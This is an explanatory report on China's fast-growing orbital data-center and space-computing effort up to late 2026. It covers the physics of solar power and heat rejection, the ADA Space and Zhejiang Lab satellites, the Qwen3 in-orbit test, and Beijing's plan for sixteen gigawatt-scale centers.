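# China's orbital data-center ecosystem and the October 2026 satellite launch

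## What did The Wire China report, and what is an orbital data center?

An orbital data center is a group of solar-powered computers in orbit that store and process data as a data center on the ground does. Chinese officials and companies more often use the wider term "space computing", which covers all data processing in orbit, from one satellite's computer to a full orbital data center. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) counts storage, analysis and decision-making aboard satellites and space stations as space computing. Most Chinese space computing projects are constellations, which are groups of satellites that an operator runs as one system.

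On October 11, 2026, The Wire China, an online magazine about Chinese business and politics, reported that China had built an ecosystem for orbital data centers in just over a year. In business, an ecosystem includes the firms that build and launch the hardware, the laboratories that develop the software, and the governments and banks that plan and pay. Chinese state media, trade outlets and foreign news organizations have independently documented many of the companies, institutes, plans and sums involved. The article came out three days before a private Chinese rocket put eight more computing satellites into orbit, so it does not cover the result of that launch.

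### How an orbital data center works

An orbital data center runs on sunlight and gives off the energy it uses as heat. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the Sun, and a good solar cell converts roughly 30 percent of that, about 400 watts, into electricity. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and can spend more than a third of each orbit in shadow, running on batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, which keeps a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. ADA Space, the private Chengdu company that built the eight October satellites, designed them for such orbits, according to Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026).

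The panels feed the chips, and the chips turn practically all of their electricity into heat. On the ground, fans or water carry that heat away. Xie Lina, of the state research academy CAICT, gives the absence of energy-hungry air or water cooling as an advantage of orbit in Ma (2026), *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge*. That is right as far as it goes, but a vacuum is also an excellent insulator. Heat can leave a satellite only as infrared radiation, from a panel called a radiator, and the power *P* that a radiator gives off follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

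*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the radiating area, *T* the temperature in kelvins, *σ* a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and *ε* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. At 27 °C and an *ε* of 0.9, each square metre radiates about 410 watts. A computer that draws 10 kilowatts therefore needs about 24 square metres of radiating surface, ignoring the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Running the radiator at 77 °C reduces this to about 13 square metres. In China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026), Sumeet Singh of the satellite operator Viasat called heat one of the biggest technical obstacles, because large radiators add mass and raise launch costs.

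Data travels by radio or by laser, either between satellites or between a satellite and the ground. Laser links carry far more data than radio, though clouds block the links to the ground. They also let several satellites share a job. The Chinese technology account 反熵 (2026), in *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空* ("China is taking a 'data center' apart and sending it into space"), divides the work into three steps: launch the computers, bring them under common software, then connect them to each other and to the ground at high speed. The software step gets less attention than the launches. Engineers have traditionally built a satellite's software, instruments and hardware as one piece and fixed its tasks before launch. Until that changes, 反熵 argues, each computing satellite is more like an expensive single-purpose device, and adding more of them mostly adds to the cost of managing them.

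### Edge computing, training and inference

On-orbit edge computing means processing a satellite's own data, such as images, in orbit so that less has to be sent down. PEGA-SUS1, an experimental Chinese satellite, is meant to work this way. According to China Daily, it could determine whether there is a fire, estimate the area and send down only those results instead of the raw pictures. An orbital data center in the full sense would also process work for other satellites or for customers on the ground, including work unrelated to space.

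The two overlap, and some planners include both in one project as separate kinds of satellite. Shanghai's Xingshu Plan, a municipal constellation project, calls for two computing satellites and 12 edge-computing satellites in its trial phase, then 50 and 100 in commercial service, according to China Daily's *Shanghai showcases satellites of its space-based computing network for AI* (2026). The systems Chinese teams have in orbit so far are mostly closer to edge computing, and 反熵 judged in September 2026 that no complete orbital data center existed yet.

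An orbital data center could be used to train AI models or to run finished ones, which is called inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes large amounts of data. It usually takes many chips that exchange results constantly, so a slow link between satellites leaves expensive processors idle. Inference runs the finished model on a new input, and one satellite can do it alone if the model fits in its memory. ADA Space deployed a finished model for inference in November 2025, when it put Qwen3, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its satellites (Xinhua, *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push*, 2026). Of the 2,800 computing satellites in the company's Star Compute programme, 2,400 would do inference and 400 would do training, according to Deng's *China launches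 eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (2026).

These projects usually measure computing power in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or POPS (quadrillions). Manufacturers usually count operations at low numerical precision, often on eight-bit whole numbers, because inference can work with less precise arithmetic and a chip can do much more of it per second. Yicai Global's *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* instead gives the planned capacity of Beijing's orbital data center in petaflops. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second on floating-point numbers, which are often more precise, so machines with equal figures in POPS and petaflops may not have equal computing power.

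Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The constellation's first 12 satellites have a combined computing capacity of 5 POPS, with up to 744 TOPS each. The average is about 420 TOPS per satellite, so 744 must be the figure for the best-equipped ones.

Sources disagree on the computing target for the finished constellation. China Daily (2025) gave it as 1,000 POPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) gives 100 quintillion, or 10²⁰, which is a hundred times as much. The difference is more likely a translation error than a new target. Chinese writes 10¹⁸ as a hundred *yi yi*, where *yi* is 10⁸, and a translator could easily turn that into "100 quintillion".

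### The reasons for computing in orbit

The largest plans for orbital data centers are motivated by electricity. A solar farm on the ground typically averages 15 to 25 percent of its rated output over a year because of night, weather and the low winter sun. A panel in a dawn-dusk orbit generates power almost continuously. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, presents orbital data centers as a possible way around strained power grids and predicts that the AI race will require terawatts of power. The whole world's electricity use averages about 3.5 terawatts. Xinhua says data centers on the ground are also reaching limits on land.

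Computing in orbit is not yet cheaper than computing on the ground. Space Daily reports that the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, which is behind the capital's orbital data center plan, aims to bring the cost in orbit close to the cost on the ground between 2028 and 2030.

The other main argument concerns data that originates in space. According to a speaker in eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026), a remote-sensing satellite, which photographs or scans the Earth, can generate about 0.1 petabyte (100 trillion bytes) of data a day. The speaker expected more than 3,000 such satellites by 2032, calling that number conservative, and 300 petabytes a day from all of them. This total assumes that every satellite generates 0.1 petabyte a day, so it is closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

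Even one satellite's share of the data is hard to send to the ground. Sending 0.1 petabyte in a day means transmitting at more than 9 gigabits per second around the clock, and a satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. AIRSAT-02, a Chinese Academy of Sciences satellite, has reached 120 gigabits per second by laser, according to 反熵. At that speed, sending the day's data would still take almost two hours of contact under clear skies.

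Processing data in orbit reduces how much has to be sent to the ground. Two of the Three-Body satellites carry X-ray detectors and an AI model that sorts gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from distant cosmic explosions. eHangzhou reports that the model is 99 percent accurate. According to 反熵, it cut the daily download for some tasks from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds. A single satellite with a modest computer can achieve this kind of reduction, even if computing in orbit never becomes as cheap as computing on the ground.

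Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, writes that SpaceX sees orbital computing as an answer to constraints on Earth, while China hopes to process data at the source. SpaceX applied in February 2026 to launch up to one million satellites for a network of orbital data centers, according to CGTN (2026). Ling's contrast fits Zhejiang Lab's work well but Beijing's plan poorly, since the planned center would sell AI computing to users on the ground, much as SpaceX's would.

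In Yicai Global's *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, Li Ye, secretary-general of a Shanghai industrial technology association, says low Earth orbit has only about 100,000 usable slots. SpaceX alone has applied for ten times that number. This scarcity is a reason to launch early, whatever the satellites are used for.

### From the first launch to October 2026

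The main public events of the Chinese effort run as follows.

- May 14, 2025: A Long March 2D rocket launches the first 12 computing satellites, which CGTN (2025) describes as ADA Space's platforms with Zhejiang Lab's computers aboard.
- November 2025: ADA Space deploys Qwen3 in orbit.
- November 27, 2025: Beijing announces its plan for an orbital data center, about 800 km up in Yicai Global's account.
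- January 29, 2026: State television reports that CASC, the main state-owned space company, will work on space-based data centers, according to Dossett (2026), in *China joins race to develop space-based data centers with 5-year plan*.
- February 2026: Zhejiang Lab reports links among six of its satellites and tests of AI models in orbit.
- April 20, 2026: Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing startup, completes its first funding round, by the date in China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) puts its financing commitments from banks at $8.4 billion.
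- June 5, 2026: Jiang (2026), in *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO*, reports a new space computing institute in Beijing.
- June 29, 2026: The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center makes its public debut, as Zhang and Li (2026) report in *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation*.
- July 18, 2026: Shanghai shows the first Xingshu satellites, still on the ground.
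- August 30, 2026: Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications announces regular experimental service on its computing satellites, according to Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026).
- September 20, 2026: China launches PEGA-SUS1.
- October 11, 2026: The Wire China publishes its report.
- October 14, 2026: A Zhuque-2E rocket from the private company LandSpace launches eight ADA Space satellites.

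The ecosystem reached the state that The Wire China reported on almost 17 months after the first launch and less than eleven months after Beijing's announcement in November 2025. Neither interval exactly matches "just over a year", but most of the organized activity was recent. Beijing's plan, the bank commitments, the two new Beijing bodies and the unveiling of Shanghai's satellites all fall within the eleven months before the article. Only two of the eleven entries before October 11 are launches. The others are plans, financing, new institutions, hardware on display, and tests or services on satellites already in orbit.

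Beijing ended the state's monopoly on space in 2014, and entrepreneurs have since formed some six hundred commercial space firms, according to *China's Space Industry*, The Wire China's separate guide to the sector's leading figures. The companies that took up orbital computing in 2025 and 2026 could therefore draw on more than a decade of private rocket and satellite building.

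## What have ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab put into orbit?

At the start of October 2026, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab shared 12 computing satellites in orbit, all from one launch on May 14, 2025. ADA Space also had three older computing satellites. Each organization counts the 12 as the start of its own programme, so many reports treat the two plans as one. The satellites have run AI models, exchanged data and sorted astronomical observations. Most of the evidence for this comes from the company and the lab.

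### The company and the laboratory

Lu Chuan, an engineer who had worked in AI and communications, founded ADA Space in Chengdu in May 2018 and is its chairman. Wang Lei, the chief executive, was previously deputy director of satellite remote sensing at China's National Disaster Reduction Center. These details come from the company's Hong Kong listing application, posted in May 2026 on HKEXnews, the stock exchange's publication site. According to the Chinese version, companies that Lu controls held about 22.8 percent of the shares, and the investor Sheng Xitai held 8.8 percent through his own companies. Those figures predate the company's stock market debut on November 13, 2026, which AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026).

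ADA Space began by working on payloads, the equipment that a satellite carries to do its job, rather than whole satellites, according to TechNode's *Adaspace Put AI on Satellites. Now It Wants to Sell Computing Time* (2026). In December 2018 it launched its first "AI application satellite", developed with a partner. These satellites use AI on their own data, for instance to discard pictures that show only cloud. Since 2023 the company has concentrated on "AI computing satellites", which it intends to also do computing for other spacecraft and for users on the ground. The first type roughly corresponds to on-orbit edge computing and the second to an orbital data center.

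Zhejiang Lab is a public research institute in Hangzhou that the Zhejiang provincial government set up in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Its director, Wang Jian, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and earlier founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Besides its work on the constellation, the lab developed Wukong AI with the China Astronaut Research and Training Center, an assistant that astronauts on the Tiangong space station have used since August 2025 to find equipment and look up documents, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*.

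The sources don't make clear which of the two organizations built what on the 12 satellites. CGTN (2026) credits the satellites to both organizations in one place and to Zhejiang Lab alone in another. ADA Space states in the listing application that it developed all 12 independently, and it includes a 744-TOPS computer among its own payloads. It also mentions an outside supplier that develops AI computing modules for it. Both organizations may well have contributed, but these accounts are not fully consistent.

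In July 2024 ADA Space signed a cooperation agreement on space computing with an unnamed research institution in Zhejiang Province, almost certainly Zhejiang Lab. The institution later ordered two computing satellites, payload services for ten more, and equipment for tracking and controlling satellites. ADA Space's list of its satellites in orbit splits the 12 from May 2025 the same way, with ten grouped together and the other two listed individually. The company also had data-sharing agreements with customers for the group of ten. The application does not link the orders to particular satellites, but these details suggest that the lab bought two satellites and paid for payload work on ten that other customers own.

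In February 2026, ADA Space gave up its surveying and mapping licence, which ended its data rights over the ten satellites. It can still monitor and control satellites for customers, but a licensed third party now has to acquire, receive and decode their images.

### Two programmes with different targets

The 12 satellites left the Jiuquan Satellite Launch Center in northwest China on a Long March 2D rocket. In the Chinese version of its company history, ADA Space calls them group 01 of Star Compute. Zhejiang Lab calls them the first group of the Three-Body Computing Constellation. Both descriptions are accurate, but some sources confuse the two programmes by applying one's target to the other. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites*, for example, says the company and the lab are working together toward 2,800 satellites, though the lab's own target is much smaller.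 Yicai Global presents Star Compute as an enlargement of the Three-Body constellation.

| | Star Compute | Three-Body Computing Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | ADA Space | Zhejiang Lab |
| First large target | 100 satellites by 2028 | About 100 satellites by 2027 |
| Next target | 1,000 satellites by 2030 | About 1,000 satellites by 2032 |
| Full size | 2,800 satellites by 2035 | 1,000 POPS of computing power |

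ADA Space's 2028 target comes from its listing application, and its later targets come from Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Li Chao, chief engineer of Zhejiang Lab's space computing research, gave the lab's satellite numbers to eHangzhou. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) attributes the 1,000 POPS figure to Wang Jian. Sources disagree on the date for all 2,800 Star Compute satellites. CGTN expected them by 2030, but 2035 is better supported because both Xinhua's report and China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) give that year.

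Adding the two programmes together would give too high a total, because one satellite can belong to both, as the first 12 do.

The programmes also differ in purpose. Zhejiang Lab mainly wants to process data from satellites. Wang told China Daily that nearly 90 percent of satellite data never reaches the ground because satellites have too little processing power aboard. Li made a weaker claim, that less than 10 percent of the data from most satellites can be used effectively. The unused data could include some that reaches the ground but isn't processed. Li argues that for processing satellite data, adding satellites brings diminishing returns once the network covers the Earth well enough. He estimates that about 1,000 satellites could revisit any point every three minutes.

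ADA Space wants Star Compute to serve autonomous vehicles, drones and robots on land, at sea and in the air, according to China Daily. The satellites would fly between 500 and 1,000 km up in several kinds of orbit, including dawn-dusk orbits.

China has approved far fewer than 2,800 Star Compute satellites. ADA Space needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, to produce and launch them. The commission approved 60 in February 2025, so the company needs further approvals to complete even its first 100. ADA Space also reports approval for 3,156 satellites from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits. That approval helps protect the company's claim to frequencies but does not authorize production in China.

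The lab's target of 1,000 POPS now looks easier to reach than its target of 1,000 satellites. Across 1,000 satellites, it would require an average of 1 POPS each, about 2.4 times the average of the first 12. ADA Space's newest payload design provides at least 10 POPS, so 100 satellites with that payload would be enough. The company also plans a payload of about 100 POPS, and 1,000 of those would reach the 100 quintillion operations per second that eHangzhou reported in February 2026. The higher figure is therefore technically conceivable, though a mistranslation of the original target is still the simpler explanation.

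### The number of satellites in orbit

The Three-Body programme had 12 satellites in orbit in February 2026. China in Space reported that number at the time, and China Daily reported the same number in June, orbiting at about 500 km. CGTN's February report mentions 39 satellites in the programme, but describes them as under development.

ADA Space's listing application gives a larger, company-wide total of 15 computing satellites in orbit in May 2026. Three are older than the other 12. XSD-18 launched in February 2024, and XSD-21 and XSD-22 followed in September 2024, carrying laser equipment and software for large AI models. The application also reports that the company had developed 18 computing satellites and launched 27 satellites of all kinds. The first figure includes satellites no longer in orbit or not yet launched, and the second includes early ones that have since come down.

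Before October 2026, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab had therefore put 12 satellites into orbit for their shared constellation, or 15 counting ADA Space's older computing satellites. The constellation grew more slowly than China in Space had predicted. In February 2026, it wrote that a second and third group would triple the constellation's size that year, which would have meant about 36 satellites. The next launch came in October and carried eight more (Faleti, 2026, *China's LandSpace Launches 10 Satellites to Advance Orbital Computing and Communications*).

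ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years. The first 12 should therefore reach the end of their design lives between May 2028 and May 2030, before either programme is due to reach full size.

### How much computing power the satellites have

Some of the twelve satellites must have less than 744 TOPS, because twelve with that much would total 8.9 POPS, well above the constellation's 5 POPS.

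ADA Space's payload history offers a likely explanation. Its fourth generation of computers provides 248 TOPS, and its fifth provides 744, exactly three times as much. If four satellites carry the larger computer and eight carry the smaller one, the total is

4 × 744 + 8 × 248 = 4,960 TOPS,

which rounds to 5 POPS. With three of the larger computers the total would be about 4.5 POPS, and with five it would be about 5.5. The company has not published this breakdown, but no other mix of the two computers comes as close.

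The total could also be lower because limits on power and heat prevent the satellites from all running at full speed at once. ADA Space uses a material that absorbs heat by changing phase, usually by melting, so a chip can run hot for a while and the heat can be released later. This suits short bursts of work better than the constant load of a data center, so the satellites may not be able to sustain even 5 POPS for long.

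The constellation's 5 POPS is roughly the computing power of one high-end data-center chip. Nvidia's specifications for a system with eight B200 chips give 72 POPS on eight-bit whole numbers, or 9 POPS per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip half of certain calculations because one of the numbers is zero. Without it, a B200 performs about 4.5 POPS. The comparison assumes that the Chinese total also refers to eight-bit arithmetic. CGTN mentions only operations, while eHangzhou's July 2026 article calls them floating-point operations, and neither gives the precision.

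Other satellites have since carried faster computers than these. Starcloud-1, an American test satellite from November 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, which performs roughly 1.5 to 4 POPS on eight-bit integers, at least twice as much as any of the 12. The exact figure depends on the version of the chip and whether sparsity is counted. ADA Space rates one of its October 2026 satellites at 32 petaflops in eight-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026).

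Storage is modest as well. The 12 satellites can hold 30 terabytes in total, an average of 2.5 each. A remote-sensing satellite that generates 0.1 petabyte a day, the example Li gives, would fill that in about seven hours. The constellation would have to process such a satellite's data as it came in and keep only the results.

The laser links can carry up to 100 gigabits per second, according to CGTN. At that rate, moving the full 30 terabytes over one link would take 40 minutes. This is fast for satellites, but each chip inside a B200 server can send the others about 7,200 gigabits per second, 72 times as much. The links are fast enough for sharing images, results and separate tasks, but they would seriously slow the training of a large model across several satellites.

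All 12 satellites fly in one orbital plane, following one another around the same ring. The distances between neighbours stay fairly steady, which makes it easier to keep lasers pointed. But as the Earth turns, any given place passes beneath the ring only about twice a day, so observing the whole planet frequently will require satellites in many other planes.

Within these limits, the satellites can run useful models. By July 2026 the lab had deployed 20 models, twice as many as in February. The largest is a remote-sensing model with 8 billion parameters. Stored at eight bits per parameter, it takes up about 8 gigabytes, small enough to run on one well-equipped satellite. According to Li, the lab is also exploring fire detection, crop monitoring and air pollution tracking.

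### The Qwen3 test

In ADA Space's best-known demonstration, in November 2025, engineers uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 language model to a satellite already in orbit. They then transmitted questions, ran the model on board and received the answers at ground stations. China Daily reported several such experiments and said each exchange was completed within two minutes.

Some sources date the test to January 2026, probably because ADA Space announced it on January 26 at an event in Beijing held by CAICT, a state research academy.

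The test showed that engineers can install a general-purpose model on a satellite after launch and get answers back. An orbital data center needs this ability because customers will want new software long before the hardware wears out. The test did not show how well the system would serve many users. Neither Xinhua nor Yicai Global says which Qwen3 model ran in orbit. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and running a small one would be a much easier test than running a large one.

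Two minutes is also slow for one answer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. A 200-token answer would take around 3.2 trillion operations, which a 744-TOPS computer could in theory do in under a hundredth of a second. In practice, reading the model from memory would stretch this to several seconds. Transmission, scheduling and other steps probably took up most of the two minutes, unless the model was large or the answer long. A user who sent a question while the satellite was out of a ground station's view would also have to wait for the next pass, unless other satellites or stations relayed the question.

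ADA Space ran this test itself, and it may not have been a world first. CGTN called it the first time anyone had deployed a large language model in orbit, but ADA Space claims an earlier world first in its company history, for running a general-purpose large model on a satellite in October 2024. The November 2025 test may have been the first to install such a model on a satellite already in orbit, a narrower achievement. China in Space writes that a demonstration satellite trained a language model in September 2024, ahead of Starcloud, but in its company history ADA Space mentions running a model at that stage, not training one.

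The company now cites these firsts in its pitch to investors. Tiber TIC's *Global space computing power race* (2026) repeats the prospectus's claims of three "world first" breakthroughs, along with the claim to the first space computing constellation.

A team from the transport technology company PCI Technology has also run its traffic-analysis model on one of ADA Space's satellites, working with ADA Space at an algorithms competition in Guangzhou. The satellite could process images of roads in orbit and send down the analysis. This is closer to a commercial service than the Qwen3 test because the software came from another company, but it was a single competition task. TechNode points out that a real service would have to take one job after another on a schedule that customers could plan around.

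### Linking six satellites

Zhejiang Lab announced in February 2026 that it had linked six of the 12 satellites. Xinhua reported that this followed almost nine months of tests in orbit. The lab also uses an operating system that pools the satellites' processors, storage and network connections, according to 反熵. In principle, an operator could submit a job without choosing a satellite, and the software would find one with free capacity. If that satellite failed or ran short of power, the software could move the job to another.

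The result is important because 12 unconnected computers are not a data center. But the lab's announcement covered only six of the 12 satellites, and it did not show that the links had reached their full 100 gigabits per second or that several satellites had run one large model together. ADA Space says in its listing application that it has "networked" all 12. The lab may have connected the other six between February and May, or the company may be using the word loosely for satellites designed to form a network.

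### Sorting gamma-ray bursts

Zhejiang Lab's gamma-ray burst model is the clearest example of useful work in orbit. It runs on the two satellites with X-ray detectors and reduces a day's data by a factor of about 10,000, from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

The main benefit is probably faster processing rather than the smaller download. Even over a fairly ordinary 100-megabit-per-second radio link, 300 megabytes would take only 24 seconds to send. Many gamma-ray bursts last seconds or minutes and leave an afterglow that fades quickly, so astronomers need to know at once where to point other telescopes. Cutting the processing time from hours to seconds could let them observe an afterglow they would otherwise miss, provided the satellite can also send the alert to the ground promptly.

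Zhejiang Lab's figure of 99 percent accuracy is difficult to judge without knowing the number and type of signals in the test. Astronomers detect only roughly one burst a day across the whole sky. If the model examined 1,000 signals a day, including one burst, and misjudged 1 percent of the others, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real burst. If the test set consisted mostly of known bursts, the 99 percent figure would be a poor measure of how often the model raises false alarms.

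### Directing robots from orbit

ADA Space has also used its constellation to give tasks to two robots on the ground, in a trial with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. There is less evidence for this trial than for the other demonstrations, and it comes from a short company profile, Space Odyssey Hub's *ADA Space*.

Assigning a robot a task is much easier than steering it continuously. A robot that receives an instruction such as "inspect this area" can carry it out with its own sensors and software after the satellite has passed. Continuous control would need an unbroken connection, which a single ring of 12 satellites cannot provide for most places on Earth. The trial is early evidence for the service ADA Space wants to offer robots and vehicles, but a dependable version would need a far larger constellation.

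## Which other companies plan orbital data centers, and what are their designs?

The largest Chinese design for an orbital data center comes from two Beijing organizations, Orbital Chenguang and the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology. They want to have 16 centers in orbit by 2035, each with about a gigawatt of power. So far they have one test satellite, Chenguang-1, which reached orbit in July 2026 and has a maximum power of 6 kilowatts. Companies in Shanghai, Guangzhou and Beijing plan constellations of smaller satellites, and some of these companies already have computers in orbit.

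The names are easy to mix up because three separate companies use *Tiansuan*, which roughly means "computing in the sky": Xingshu Tiansuan, Dongfang Tiansuan and Zhongke Tiansuan. The experimental constellation led by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications is also called Tiansuan.

### The company and institute behind the Beijing plan

Zhang Shancong directs the Astro-future Institute and is chief scientist of Orbital Chenguang. *Beijing space lab targets orbital data centers for AI era* (Seibo, 2025) calls the company Beijing Orbit Twilight Technology. The institute leads a consortium of companies and research bodies that had 24 members when it was founded in November 2025. A year later it had 54, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026) ("Space data center test platform enters operation").

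The computer maker Lenovo and Beijing's city government back the institute, according to China in Space's *Potential Space Data Centers Attracts Interest From State and Commercial Enterprises*. The institute raised its first funding in June 2025, and Orbital Chenguang existed by that November. Orbital Chenguang, not the institute, obtained the $8.4 billion in bank commitments.

Accounts of who designed Chenguang-1 differ. *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* ("Lijian-1 launches five satellites") (付, 2026) credits Orbital Chenguang with the overall design and the satellite maker Spacety with the construction. Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* ("Beijing begins testing computing in orbit") (2026) credits the institute with the overall design of the mission. Zhang holds posts at both Orbital Chenguang and the institute, so they may not divide the work sharply.

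### The design and its orbit

The plan places all 16 centers in a dawn-dusk orbit, 700 to 800 km up. Each center would be far too large for one rocket, so it would go up in modules that dock in space. Zhang told Yicai Global that Chenguang-1 would serve as the standard module. The full system also includes relay satellites and a ground control network.

A dawn-dusk orbit works because the Earth is slightly fatter at the equator than at the poles. The extra mass pulls on a satellite unevenly and slowly turns the plane of its orbit, at a rate of

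*Ω̇* = −(3/2) *J*₂ (*R*/*a*)² *n* cos *i*

Here *J*₂ is a measure of the bulge (about 0.00108), *R* the Earth's radius at the equator, *a* the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre, *n* its angular speed and *i* the tilt of its orbit relative to the equator. The Earth moves around the Sun by about 0.986 degrees a day. An orbital plane that turns at the same rate keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. At 750 km this requires a tilt of about 98.4 degrees, which takes the satellite close to both poles. Engineers choose the launch time so that the plane lies along the line between day and night.

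At this height, the orbit passes through the Earth's shadow for roughly two and a half months a year, around one of the solstices, although Beijing Daily describes the sunlight there as available 24 hours a day. At worst, a satellite spends a little under 20 minutes of each 100-minute orbit in the dark. A data center would need batteries for those weeks or would have to slow its computers.

The steady direction of the light also simplifies the structure, because the solar panels can always face the Sun while the radiators stay edge-on to it and give off heat into dark space. A structure with very large panels would also lose altitude much more slowly at 700 km than at 400 km, because the air is thinner.

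The main disadvantage is intermittent contact with users. A satellite in this orbit passes over any city mostly around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local solar time, so a customer in Beijing who submits a job at noon may have no data center overhead. That is probably why the design includes relay satellites.

### The three phases

In the first phase, from 2025 to 2027, the institute and its partners test power supply and cooling in orbit, launch experimental computing and relay satellites, and complete a first computing constellation. The second phase, from 2028 to 2030, adds a second constellation and focuses on cost. Docking, assembly and the mass production of satellites begin only in the third phase, from 2031 to 2035.

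The computing targets rise much faster than this schedule suggests. Yicai Global reported in November 2025 that the constellation would reach 1,000 petaflops within three years and 400,000 petaflops by 2030, which it said would match the combined capacity of all of China's data centers on the ground at that time. The 2030 target falls before assembly of the large centers starts, so ordinary satellites would have to meet it.

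Chenguang-1 is rated at 25,000 TOPS, or 25 POPS, so 40 satellites like it would provide 1,000 POPS and 16,000 would provide 400,000. Even these totals are too high for a direct comparison with the targets, because the 25 POPS rating is for four-bit arithmetic and the targets, which are in petaflops, are probably for higher precision.

Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*, published a few days after Yicai Global's report, gives a later date, with the orbital system overtaking China's existing data centers by 2035. This date fits the phases better because the large centers would be complete by then.

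Beijing alone had 82,000 petaflops of AI computing on the ground in mid-2026, according to Beijing Daily, after adding 22,000 in six months. If the figures use comparable numerical precision, the first orbital target of 1,000 petaflops equals about eight days of that growth.

One satellite had flown by the end of November 2026, with 13 months of the first phase left. Zhang said then that work on a second-generation test satellite, and on power, cooling and assembly in orbit, would speed up in 2027. He described the next step as small-scale demonstration use. He did not announce a launch date for the new satellite. A working constellation by the end of 2027 now looks unlikely unless the partners launch several satellites at once.

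### Megawatts, one gigawatt or sixteen

Reports give the Beijing plan's power as megawatts, one gigawatt or 16 gigawatts. All three figures trace back to the November 2025 announcement, and two of them are compatible.

Seibo reports that the constellation's 16 data centers could together receive about 16 gigawatts of solar power, or about one gigawatt each. China in Space also describes 16 linked data centers on a gigawatt scale.

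The one-gigawatt figure is for a single center. Xinhua reported that the city planned "a massive, centralized space data center" with a capacity of more than one gigawatt, and Zhang told Yicai Global about a gigawatt-level hub. Neither report includes the number of hubs, so readers could easily mistake one gigawatt for the capacity of the whole project.

The megawatt figure comes from later in the same Xinhua article, which says the third phase ends in a "megawatt-scale" data center. The figure is almost certainly a mistake. According to the article, that center is expected to have more computing power than all of China's data centers on the ground. At Chenguang-1's ratio of 25 POPS to 6 kilowatts, 400,000 POPS would take about 96 megawatts even with four-bit arithmetic, far more than a few megawatts. With 16-bit arithmetic, it would take perhaps four times as much. In Chinese, a gigawatt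 is often written as "a million kilowatts", so a translator could have arrived at a megawatt by missing the "kilo".

The target is therefore about one gigawatt per center and 16 gigawatts in total. Each center would need roughly 170,000 times the maximum power of Chenguang-1.

### Chenguang-1 in orbit

A Lijian-1 rocket from the company CAS Space carried Chenguang-1 and four other satellites into orbit from Jiuquan on July 24, 2026. The institute had expected a launch in late 2025 or early 2026.

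Tianyi-48 is very likely the builder's own name for Chenguang-1, since Tianyi is the Chinese name of Spacety. The launch notice *我国成功发射天仪48星等5颗卫星* ("China launches Tianyi-48 and four other satellites"; 马 and 李, 2026) lists Tianyi-48 with the same four companions and does not mention Chenguang-1.

The satellite weighs about 400 kg. It carries a commercial server and a small camera, according to 宋 (2026), in *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨* ("Satellites with AI computing payloads reach orbit"). The server has eight processor cards. The cards must be fairly modest, or run below full speed, because Nvidia's server with eight B200 chips can draw about 14 kilowatts, more than twice the satellite's maximum power.

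Chenguang-1 is still much more powerful than the satellites that ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab launched in 2025. Chips usually run about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so 25 POPS at four bits would be about 12.5 POPS at eight. That is two and a half times the combined 5 POPS of the first 12 Three-Body satellites, if that total is for eight-bit arithmetic. Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told Beijing Daily that such a server is a basic unit of a data center and could compute for other satellites as well as the one carrying it.

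The flight's main purpose is to test two pieces of equipment that a larger center would need. The first is a concentrator solar cell, which uses mirrors or lenses to focus sunlight onto a small area of semiconductor. This saves expensive material but requires the panel to point accurately at the Sun. The second is a flexible radiator made with graphene, a form of carbon that spreads heat very well. Radiating 6 kilowatts of heat at 27 °C takes about 15 square metres of surface, and a flexible panel can fold up for launch and open in orbit.

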